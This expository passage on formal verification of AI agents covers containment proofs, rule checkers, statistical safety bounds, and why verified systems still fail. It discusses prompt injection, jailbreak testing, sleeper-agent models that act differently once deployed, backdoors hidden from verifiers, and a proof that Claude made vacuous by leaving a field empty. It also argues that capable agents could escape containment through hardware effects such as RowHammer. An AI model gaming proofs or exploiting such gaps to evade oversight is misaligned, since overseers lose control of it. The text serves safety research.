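Their theorem compares a simple formal model M of the software with a more detailed one, I. The policy Π is a condition on the state before each step, the requested action, its effect on the outside world, and the state afterwards. The theorem has two premises:

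1. In M, every step satisfies Π, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Every step of I has a matching step in M with the same action, and if the step in M satisfies Π, so does the step in I.

Every run of I therefore satisfies Π, no matter what chooses the actions. The proof is a simulation argument like the one for the braking vehicle. A pipeline built on Anthropic's Claude wrote the formal models and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

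This result doesn't depend on the language model's training or goals, so it would still hold with a far more capable model. But it requires what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface. If the agent can also run Python code directly, it can read any file without requesting a "read" action, and the theorem doesn't apply. The proof can't establish this assumption, which belongs to the trusted base along with the policy and the systems underneath the software.

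A broader interface also weakens the guarantee. If the approved tools include a command line, the agent can do almost anything. If they include email, the PocketFlow policy allows the assistant to send the invoices to the stranger, because it restricts which tools run but not who receives the messages. A stricter policy could limit the recipients, since Π may refer to an action's inputs, but it could not require the emails to be truthful. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because these depend on what the text means.

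A valid proof can also be worthless, as one trial showed. The policy template had no suitable field for a document-searching agent's actions, and when Claude could see the agent's code, it left a field of the template empty. A rule such as "every recorded read is permitted" is then true because the formal model never records a read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three automatic checks meant to catch weak specifications.

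A proof that assumes nothing about the language model cannot show that the assistant will finish its task, because the model might request a forbidden file repeatedly until it runs out of steps.

### Rules for sequences of tool calls

Whether an action is harmful often depends on what happened before it. Deleting a file is fine if the user approved it, and a payment may be dangerous because the account number came from a stranger's email. A formal model can capture this by treating the agent's behaviour as a sequence of tool calls, with a rule such as

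for every file f: the agent deletes f ⇒ the user approved deleting f earlier.

Software can check such rules before each call. It can also check a whole plan before the agent uses any tools, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) proposes. Their tool turns the plan into a finite-state formal model and runs a model checker on it. If the plan breaks a rule, the agent gets the counterexample and can repair the plan. *Soteria* (2026) combines the two approaches by verifying plans and using a monitor to block forbidden calls.

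#### Enforcing rules without a proof

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, the software asks the user to confirm. In tests with a household robot, the rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks the agent carried out from as much as 79% to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also caught over 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run.

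Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well such rules handle hazards that nobody has described. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of the risky programs, but some protected only the sensitive files named in o1's examples, not similar ones. Of the robot's rules, one didn't prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove, and another banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

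#### Proving that the rule-checking code is correct

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. A language model turns a request such as "no emails outside the company" into a short Python function and a list of conditions that the function must meet. A program verifier proves that it meets them, and the function then checks each action the agent proposes. These are the average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of attacks:

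| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| A language model judges each action | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 63.3% |

The proof may have contributed little to this result. The unverified judge also stopped every attack, and when Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Task completion depended heavily on how the system intervened. The agent completed only 38.1% of tasks when the system blocked a whole action for breaking a rule, but 63.3% when it blocked single tool calls and asked the agent to plan again.

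The proof also leaves out the first step of the check, in which another language model reads the agent's text and extracts the function's inputs, such as a list of recipients. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text names a recipient without giving an address, but the extracted list includes an address. The verified function would then correctly check a made-up address.

#### What the sequence leaves out

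A sequence of tool calls leaves out the language model's internal reasoning and the meaning of its messages, and it may also leave out facts that a rule needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules, such as "no payment without approval", to recorded runs of agents. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type.

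Adding information about where data came from helped, but attackers can fake that information. One planted line of text defeated a simple check that relied on it in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each piece of data to the lookup that produced it.

Blocking unsafe actions may also do little to help agents complete tasks safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. They consider writing the rules the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from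 English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

### A probability distribution over responses

Rules about actions can't stop an assistant from revealing a private address in its reply to a user. For cases like this, it helps to model the probabilities that the language model computes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response.

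#### Exact bounds for one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to bound the chance that a response to a given prompt is acceptable. The tool builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.80 and unacceptable ones totalling 0.05. The remaining 0.15 belongs to responses it hasn't resolved, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.80 and 0.95. Exploring more of the tree narrows this range.

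Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if this probability is at least 90% and risky if it is lower. They tested five open-weight language models on 300 prompts that combined a request for toxic text with instructions designed to defeat safety training. Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 prompts and risky on 54, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B was safe on 1 and risky on 279. The bounds were too wide to classify the other prompts. Each prompt took about two minutes.

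A "safe" prompt can still produce toxic text one time in ten. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Agents often write far longer responses. The bounds hold only for sampling directly from the language model's own probabilities, which outsiders often can't see. A program also has to decide which responses are acceptable, and for toxicity this was another trained classifier.

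Results from the same tool are a reason not to rely on a language model's written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues examined reasoning texts containing code that passed a security check. For 22% of these texts from one model and 49% from another, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing the same check.

#### Statistical bounds for many prompts

For longer responses, people can draw prompts at random and count the failures. Suppose an assistant answers 3,000 independently sampled prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

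p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

With no failures in 3,000 samples, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. This is a case of the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses for safety filters based on language models. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

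A failure rate limit of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million samples without a failure.

The limit applies only to the distribution the prompts were sampled from. Suppose one odd phrase always makes the assistant reveal private data, and it appears in one of every 100,000 prompts in this distribution. There is a 97% chance that none of the 3,000 samples contains it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every time, even if the limit is correct.

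*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes the distribution of prompts explicit. Its programming language lets people describe possible situations as a graph, and programs draw independent prompts from that graph. In simulated driving scenes with right turns in the rain, the image-reading language model Qwen-VL gave a safe answer at most 10% of the time, a bound that holds with high confidence. Others can inspect the graph and argue about what it omits, which is hard to do with an informal collection of test prompts.

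Conversations need more care because each reply can influence the next question. By the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound, a 99.9% guarantee for each reply falls to about 90% over 100 replies. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to tighten this kind of bound by dividing conversations into modes and bounding the risk within and between them. The 3,000 samples also don't establish the 99.9% guarantee for each reply in a conversation, since earlier replies may lead to prompts that are very rare in the original distribution.

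A simple solution is to count each whole conversation as one sample. The C3LLM method uses a graph of questions that invite harmful answers, with links between questions of similar meaning. It samples conversations by following random paths through the graph, then bounds the probability that a conversation contains a harmful response.

### Regions of similar sentences

Sampling can't cover every way of asking the same question. A verifier could in principle cover infinitely many phrasings at once, if they could be described as a mathematical set. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) try to describe them using embeddings, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings should be close together.

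One of the team's tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot could give a fixed, honest answer. The team drew a small region around the embedding of each example sentence and tried to prove that a classifier gives every point in the region the same, correct label. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger network that produces the embeddings.

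They compared cubes of two sizes with boxes fitted around edited versions of each sentence. They also checked how many newly generated sentences fell inside any of the regions.

| Task | Region around each sentence | Regions verified | New sentences inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about being a robot | Small cube | 88.7% | 1.95% |
| | Cube ten times as wide | 0% | 38.5% |
| | Box around edited versions | 1.8% | 47.7% |
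| Medical questions | Small cube | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| | Cube ten times as wide | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| | Box around edited versions | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no sentences apart from the original examples. The larger cubes contain many more, but the proofs usually fail. Boxes fitted to real sentences are a better compromise. A more precise verifier and a classifier trained on difficult points inside the boxes raised the share of boxes verified to 45% for robot questions and 82% for medical ones.

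These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The last column counts sentences in all regions, including regions the verifier couldn't prove. The new sentences also came from automatic edits, such as typos and changes in word order, and the same kinds of edits had determined the shape of the boxes. Real users may phrase things very differently.

Casadio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the embedding gap. Most points in a region correspond to no sentence, and a region may contain a sentence that means something else. A language model rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If this sentence falls inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label it as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

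### Matching properties to abstractions

For the office assistant, the choice might look like this:

| Safety property | Suitable abstraction | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| It never reads files outside one folder | Arbitrary source of actions | It has no other way to read files |
| It never deletes a file without approval | Arbitrary source of actions, with a rule about earlier events | The software records only genuine approvals |
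| It reveals private addresses in at most 0.1% of conversations | Probability distribution | Real conversations follow the sampled distribution, and the test recognises every leak |
| It recognises questions about whether it is a robot | Regions of similar sentences | Users' questions fall inside verified regions |
| It never deceives its user | None of these | |

The second row combines two abstractions because a rule checker is ordinary software. The checker can be verified against an arbitrary source of actions to prove that no unapproved deletion gets through. Moon and Varshney's theorem allows this because the policy can refer to a state that records earlier approvals.

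Restating a property in terms of actions is often worthwhile. Proving that an assistant ignores malicious instructions would require a proof about how a language model interprets text. If the property is instead that the assistant sends invoices only to approved addresses, the proof doesn't depend on that interpretation and would hold even if a stranger's email completely fooled the model. The drawback is that the assistant couldn't send an invoice to a new client until somebody approved the address.

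Deception cannot be restated in this way, because a true message and a false one can be the same type of action. Researchers could have a judge label sampled conversations and use the labels to estimate an upper bound on the rate of deception. This bound would cover only the deception that the judge recognises, and it would assume that the language model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Moon and Varshney point to earlier experiments with "sleeper agents", language models that distinguish training from deployment and whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. Three thousand honest test conversations would be weak evidence of how such a model behaves after deployment.

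## Why have systems that were proved correct still failed?

A proof that an office assistant can read files in only one folder holds only if the computer behaves as the formal model describes. The processor, memory and operating system belong to the trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not check. Most faults found in verified systems have been in the trusted base. Many came from simplifications that looked harmless, such as treating computer arithmetic as exact.

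### Arithmetic that is not exact

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. A standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but only every second one just above that. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, so the computer calculates (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ as 0. With 64-bit numbers it gets the right answer, 1.

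Suppose that for images taken 2 metres from the obstacle, the braking vehicle's network computes

reading = 7.8 − 5 × ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴).

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic will prove that the reading is 2.8 and that the vehicle therefore stops. But on a processor that uses 32-bit numbers, the reading is 7.8 and the vehicle hits the obstacle. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but somebody could build one on purpose.

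Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose real robustness differed sharply from what a leading verifier calculated, even though the verifier's method is exact in theory. They could also hide a backdoor, a secret behaviour that a particular input sets off, from the verifier. Tiny changes to the weights stopped this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

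Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that a verifier can be wrong even about a network nobody has tampered with. They took image classifiers trained to be robust, adjusted the brightness of ordinary images, and searched for very similar images that the network classified differently. They found some where the verifier had reported that none existed. Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, so a small safety margin should cover most of them, such as proving that a reading is at most 2.99 when the limit is 3. Such a margin doesn't protect against a network designed to turn a rounding error into a difference of 5 metres.

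A more careful verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the exact answer always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this is still not enough, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) illustrate this with 64-bit numbers, which keep 53 binary digits:

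| Order of addition | What the computer gets | Limits from careful rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact answer is 2⁵³ + 2, and both pairs of limits contain it. But a verifier that adds in the second order rules out 2⁵³, the result a computer gets by adding in the first order. This matters in practice because graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and the order of addition can vary between devices and sometimes between runs.

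Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where the limits contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain whatever the deployed computer outputs. To test for practical soundness, they built networks with hidden detectors for the precision and order of the arithmetic operations. These networks behave well under the verifier's arithmetic and badly under the deployed computer's. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Practical soundness takes much more computation, since the limits must cover every order of operations the hardware might use. The Continental slides describe two follow-up verifiers that take this order into account.

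### The code around the verified code

A distributed system keeps its data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when machines crash and messages go missing. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs across three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
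|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashes if a client's request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible software libraries, the tool accepts incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | The specification does not rule out carrying out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and to other computers. The formal model replaces this code with assumptions about what it does. Chapar's algorithms, for example, were meant for reliable connections, but its shim layer sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived twice, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which one user could see a reply but not the message it answered. In Verdi, a client could hide a second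 command in the name of the data it requested, after which the server gave wrong answers to later requests.

These bugs resemble Smith's example of the missile-warning system whose model left out the rising moon. Chapar's proof was valid for connections that never repeat a message.

As the last row shows, Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, even though they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them. Even mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The bugs that did turn up were in interface code, which was typically only a few hundred lines long and therefore practical to test. The team built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

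Three research prototypes are a small sample, though. Fonseca and colleagues also excluded bugs in the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware, so their finding that the bugs lay at the interfaces partly reflects where they looked.

A test from April 2026 did find a bug at a lower level. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes this test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that any data smaller than 1 gigabyte come back unchanged after compression and decompression. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude look for bugs. In about 19 hours and 105 million automated test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads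 archive files.

It also found a serious bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too big for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23, so the program can write far more data than it has room for. A malicious 156-byte file was enough to trigger the bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point. In Lean's logic, a sequence of bytes exists without needing memory, so a theorem about lean-zip could not have exposed the problem.

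The post compares this result with tests of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. In 2011, researchers found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### Memory cells that affect each other

The hardware is the layer below the runtime. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which slowly leaks away, so the memory chip refreshes it many times a second. The cells holding these charges sit in rows, packed so tightly that activating one row slightly disturbs its neighbours. If a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose their charge and their bits flip. Researchers described this effect, known as RowHammer, in detail in 2014, and a year later a team at Google used it to take full control of a computer from an ordinary program.

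Formal models of software usually treat memory as a table in which changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. With RowHammer, a program can change data it has no permission to access by repeatedly reading its own data. The formal model has no step that corresponds to this change, so we can no longer infer that what was proved about the model holds for the real machine. For example, a program that was proved never to write to another program's memory might still alter that memory.

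A single flipped bit can do a lot of damage to a neural network. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping one particular bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Any proof about the network assumed the original weight, so it doesn't cover the network after the flip.

One of the proofs about the seL4 kernel shows that programs cannot alter each other's data without permission. Its developers state that they assume the hardware works as specified, has not been tampered with, and runs within its intended operating conditions. The original proofs also assumed that some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches were correct. A RowHammer attack would show that one of the assumptions is false for a particular memory chip, without refuting the seL4 theorem.

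Changing the formal model to allow for RowHammer is difficult. If any bit may flip at any time, almost nothing is provable, because the flipped bit could be in the kernel's record of access permissions. A limited assumption works better, such as "at most one bit flips in each 64-bit word before the memory is next checked". Error-correcting memory can then repair the flipped bit before the software reads it. Someone would still have to test whether attacks on real chips can exceed that limit.

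RowHammer clearly illustrates Fetzer's point that programs run on physical machines. The proofs treated memory as a mathematical table of entries, but the chip stored those entries as electric charges that leak. Once researchers had found the false assumption, hardware makers could work on the chips, and the proofs did not have to change.

### Proofs about compiled programs

Another response is to build the formal model at a lower level, so that the proof relies on fewer assumptions. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and if it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. Proving properties of the compiled instructions directly avoids having to trust the compiler.

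Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest project of this kind, a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem. Anthropic and Theorem wrote specifications based on tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source libraries on automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash. Claude then wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification requires that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks.

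The proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, as the Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the automated tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

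Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised this as a central objection to program verification in the 1970s. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read, discuss and use its proof, and that nobody would do that for long, tedious proofs about programs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, returns to the older case against verification now that AI has made engineers enthusiastic about it. The objection is now much weaker for the proofs themselves because Rocq's small kernel checks every line, but people still need to read the theorems and the formal model of the processor.

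The results have several limits:

- The formal model describes a program with a single thread and a fixed memory budget, running on a RISC-V processor under a simplified version of Linux. As Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library.
- The theorems cover the entry points that the tests used. The rest of a library may still have bugs.
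- A program that quietly returns a wrong answer can satisfy the specification, unless one of its internal checks notices.

The first limit comes from working at a lower level. A proof about machine code covers only that machine code, so someone who compiles the same library for a laptop needs a new proof, whereas a proof about the source code can cover every processor if the compilers are correct.

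*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives an idea of how much harder the laptop is. Before an ordinary C program on x86 reaches its own code, it typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as its RISC-V counterpart. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions on x86 and 14 on RISC-V. Leip's team proved a security property for complete runs of one such x86 program, but the theorem assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program. RowHammer would break the last assumption. The theorem also allows the program to crash before it reaches its own code.

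*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to ARM machine code from the messaging app Signal. The Google DeepMind system proved properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and the formal model of the processor.

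Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the move to machine code but considers the remaining trusted base "huge", because it includes descriptions of both the processor and how Linux runs programs. Keles wants people to say which properties of which program they have proved, instead of calling software "formally verified". That seems right, and the bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar support it. Still, 26,000 lines are few enough for people to read, and a processor model can be used for every program that runs on that processor, so checking the model carefully benefits all of them.

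### Do strong optimisers find what the abstraction leaves out?

The failures so far were accidents or the work of human attackers, but an AI system optimising for some goal might itself find and use whatever the formal model omits. Two experiments with evolved hardware are the classic examples.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. The algorithm tested each candidate on a real reconfigurable chip, kept the best ones, and produced new candidates by combining and randomly changing them. After a few thousand generations, it had produced a circuit that could do this with at most 100 cells and no clock. Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They presumably acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects.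 In the usual digital model of a chip, cells influence each other only by sending zeros and ones along wires. You could therefore prove in that model that disabling these cells makes no difference, and the proof would be correct even though the real chip behaves differently.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. Some of the evolved circuits were radios instead. They picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. A formal model of the circuit alone would have left out the computers.

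The argument from these cases to AI safety goes roughly like this:

1. Every practical formal model leaves out some real effects.
2. Some of those effects would help an AI system achieve its goal or get around a restriction.
3. A strong enough optimiser will find them.
4. So proofs become less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

The first premise is true, but it applies only to what a formal model omits. The containment proof by Moon and Varshney covers any request the language model could make through the verified interface, so a cleverer language model gains nothing there. It would have to find another route, such as a flaw in the hardware.

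Whether an omitted effect is useful depends on the task. Thompson's circuit had to measure time without a clock, so subtle physical effects were useful. Flipping bits in memory doesn't help a vehicle that can stop by braking. Containment is the worst case, because if an agent's goal rewards reading a forbidden file and a proof rules out every ordinary way to read it, the only ways left are those the formal model omits.

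The third premise needs the most qualification. Evolution found these effects because it tested every candidate on physical hardware. If Thompson had used a purely digital simulator, evolution could not have selected for effects that the simulator lacked. A network trained in simulation and then left unchanged is similarly unlikely to depend on quirks of the chip it later runs on. But agents that learn by acting on real computers do get feedback from physical hardware. An AI system that has read about RowHammer could also plan an attack without trial and error, which evolution could not do.

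The two experiments are remembered because they were surprising, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Neither circuit came with a proof, and evolution is a weak optimiser by today's standards, so the experiments don't show how the danger grows with capability. The conclusion is plausible for agents that can run their own code on real machines and have something to gain by escaping, but much less plausible for a braking controller with fixed weights.

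#### Staying where the formal model is valid

Defenders of formal verification can reply that a specification may also require the system to stay in situations where its formal model is accurate. Chip designers have long done something similar. In a conventional chip, a clock makes each part wait until the voltages have settled before reading them as zeros and ones. This rules out tricks like those in Thompson's circuit, but it makes the digital model a very accurate description of the chip.

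Using a formal model to prove that the system stays where the model is valid is not circular. Let R be the set of abstract states in which every real step has a match in the formal model. Suppose the system starts in R, and a proof shows that the formal model never leaves R. Then the first real step has a match that ends in R, so the second real step does too, and so on for the whole run. The guarantee holds even if the formal model is completely wrong outside R.

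For RowHammer, R could contain the states in which no memory row has been activated more than a certain number of times since its last refresh. The ordinary table of memory entries has no rows or refreshes, so the formal model would need to add them. The system would also need a way to count activations and slow a program down before any row reached the limit.

The difficulty is knowing R. Before researchers understood RowHammer, few people would have thought to limit how often a program may read its own data. Broad restrictions can help with undiscovered effects. An agent that can only run programs from a short approved list can't write its own loop to hammer the memory, even if the person who made the list had never heard of RowHammer. But the same restriction prevents the agent from writing and running the small programs that make coding agents useful.

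## How can an abstraction suited to a safety property be found?

People chose most of the abstractions described so far by hand. The designers of RSS decided that a limit on braking was enough to describe another driver, and the TaxiNet team settled on five positions and three headings. Counterexample-guided refinement automates part of this work, but someone must still supply a formal model with cells to split. Researchers have tried to find suitable abstractions more systematically, by calculation, by learning and by building them from parts. They have also looked for proofs that need no cells.

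### Merging states that make no difference to the property

Suppose a formal model of a vehicle has five states and the only question is whether the vehicle ever collides. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

| From | Sun | Cloud | Fog | Stopped | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in sun | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| Driving under cloud | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 0 |
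| Driving in fog | 0 | 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Collided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

An algorithm called partition refinement finds the coarsest grouping that is still a bisimulation:

1. Start with two blocks, one containing Collided and one containing everything else, because the property distinguishes nothing more.
2. Compare the probabilities of moving into Collided. This is 1% from Fog and zero from Sun, Cloud and Stopped, so Fog gets its own block.
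3. Compare the probabilities of moving into Fog. This is 10% from Sun and Cloud but zero from Stopped, so Stopped gets its own block.
4. Compare again. Sun and Cloud both have a 70% chance of staying in the block they share, a 10% chance of fog and a 20% chance of stopping. Nothing is left to split.

The result has four states and gives exactly the same risk of collision as the original, 4.8% from Fog and 1.6% from Sun or Cloud. A different property could give a different result. If the battery could overheat only in sunshine and the specification prohibited overheating, the algorithm would have to keep Sun and Cloud as separate states.

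*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) gives the algorithm's running time as roughly the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. The algorithm can therefore reduce a set of states only if they can all be listed and there are fairly few of them to begin with.

Like any exact bisimulation, the grouping is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If the chance of fog after Cloud were 10.1% instead of 10%, the algorithm would put Sun and Cloud in separate blocks and merge nothing.

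Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether two states match with a distance between them. Their setting is a Markov decision process in which each action a earns a reward r between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a natural choice of weights, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions a, of (1 − γ) × |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × T(s, t, a).

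The next-state probabilities of s can be turned into those of t by moving probability between states. If moving a probability p from state u to state v counts as p × d(u, v), T is the smallest possible total for these moves. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge.

For collisions, the state Collided can be given a reward of 1 and every other state 0, with γ set to 0.99. The distance then bounds the difference between two states' *discounted* probabilities of a collision, which weight a collision n steps away by 0.99ⁿ. The bound holds because two states can differ in value only through their immediate rewards or where the vehicle goes next, and the formula includes both.

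With the 10.1% figure, and a 19.9% chance of stopping, turning the row for Sun into the row for Cloud means moving 0.2 from Sun to Cloud and 0.001 from Stopped to Fog. The distance between Stopped and Fog is about 0.045, so the distance x between Sun and Cloud satisfies

x = 0.99 × (0.2x + 0.001 × 0.045), which gives x ≈ 0.00006.

An engineer could reasonably merge two states this close. Ferns and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance and grouping states that lie within it.

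The discount is this measure's main weakness for safety. A collision 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one, so two states can be very close by this measure and still differ a lot in their long-run risk. The measure also takes more computation than exact merging, growing with roughly the fourth power of the number of states.

### Learning the abstraction from data

When a system has too many states to list, a neural network can learn which ones to group. This is the case for a system with eight continuous variables, and even more so for one that takes camera images as input.

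Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, start with a controller that has learned its task by trial and error. They train an encoder that turns each concrete state into a short string of zeros and ones, which serves as the abstract state. They also learn the transition probabilities between abstract states and train a new controller that imitates the original but sees only the abstract states. The encoder copies labels such as "unsafe" into the string, so it cannot group an unsafe state with a safe one.

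The method also measures its own error. L_P is the average gap between the next abstract state that the formal model predicts and the one that really follows, and L_R is the average error in the reward. The average distance between a concrete state and its abstract state is then at most

(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ).

Tests of the method used five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. A model checker computed the discounted probability of failure in each learned formal model. Putting the measured values of L_R and L_P into the formula gives the last column.

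| Task | Variables | Abstract states | Failure probability in the formal model | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 3.2% | 40 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 2 | 1,024 | 0% | 39 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | 6 | 8,192 | 0.2% | 68 |
| Land a spacecraft | 8 | 16,384 | 7.0% | 15 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 3.5% | 56 |

A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so a bound of 15 gives no information. Leaving out the reward term hardly changes this. To limit the error to 0.05, L_P would have to be about 260 times smaller than the lowest value in these tests. The formal models are probably much better than the bounds suggest. For the spacecraft, the total reward differed by only 0.04 between the formal model and the simulator. But this is a test result, and the bound was meant to give a stronger guarantee than a test can.

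The bound also averages over the states the controller visits, so the abstraction can be badly wrong at a rarely visited state without affecting the bound much. A second bound covers any two concrete states that share a string, but it gets looser the less often the controller visits them. In continuous spaces, the probability of visiting any exact state is usually zero, which leaves the second bound undefined.

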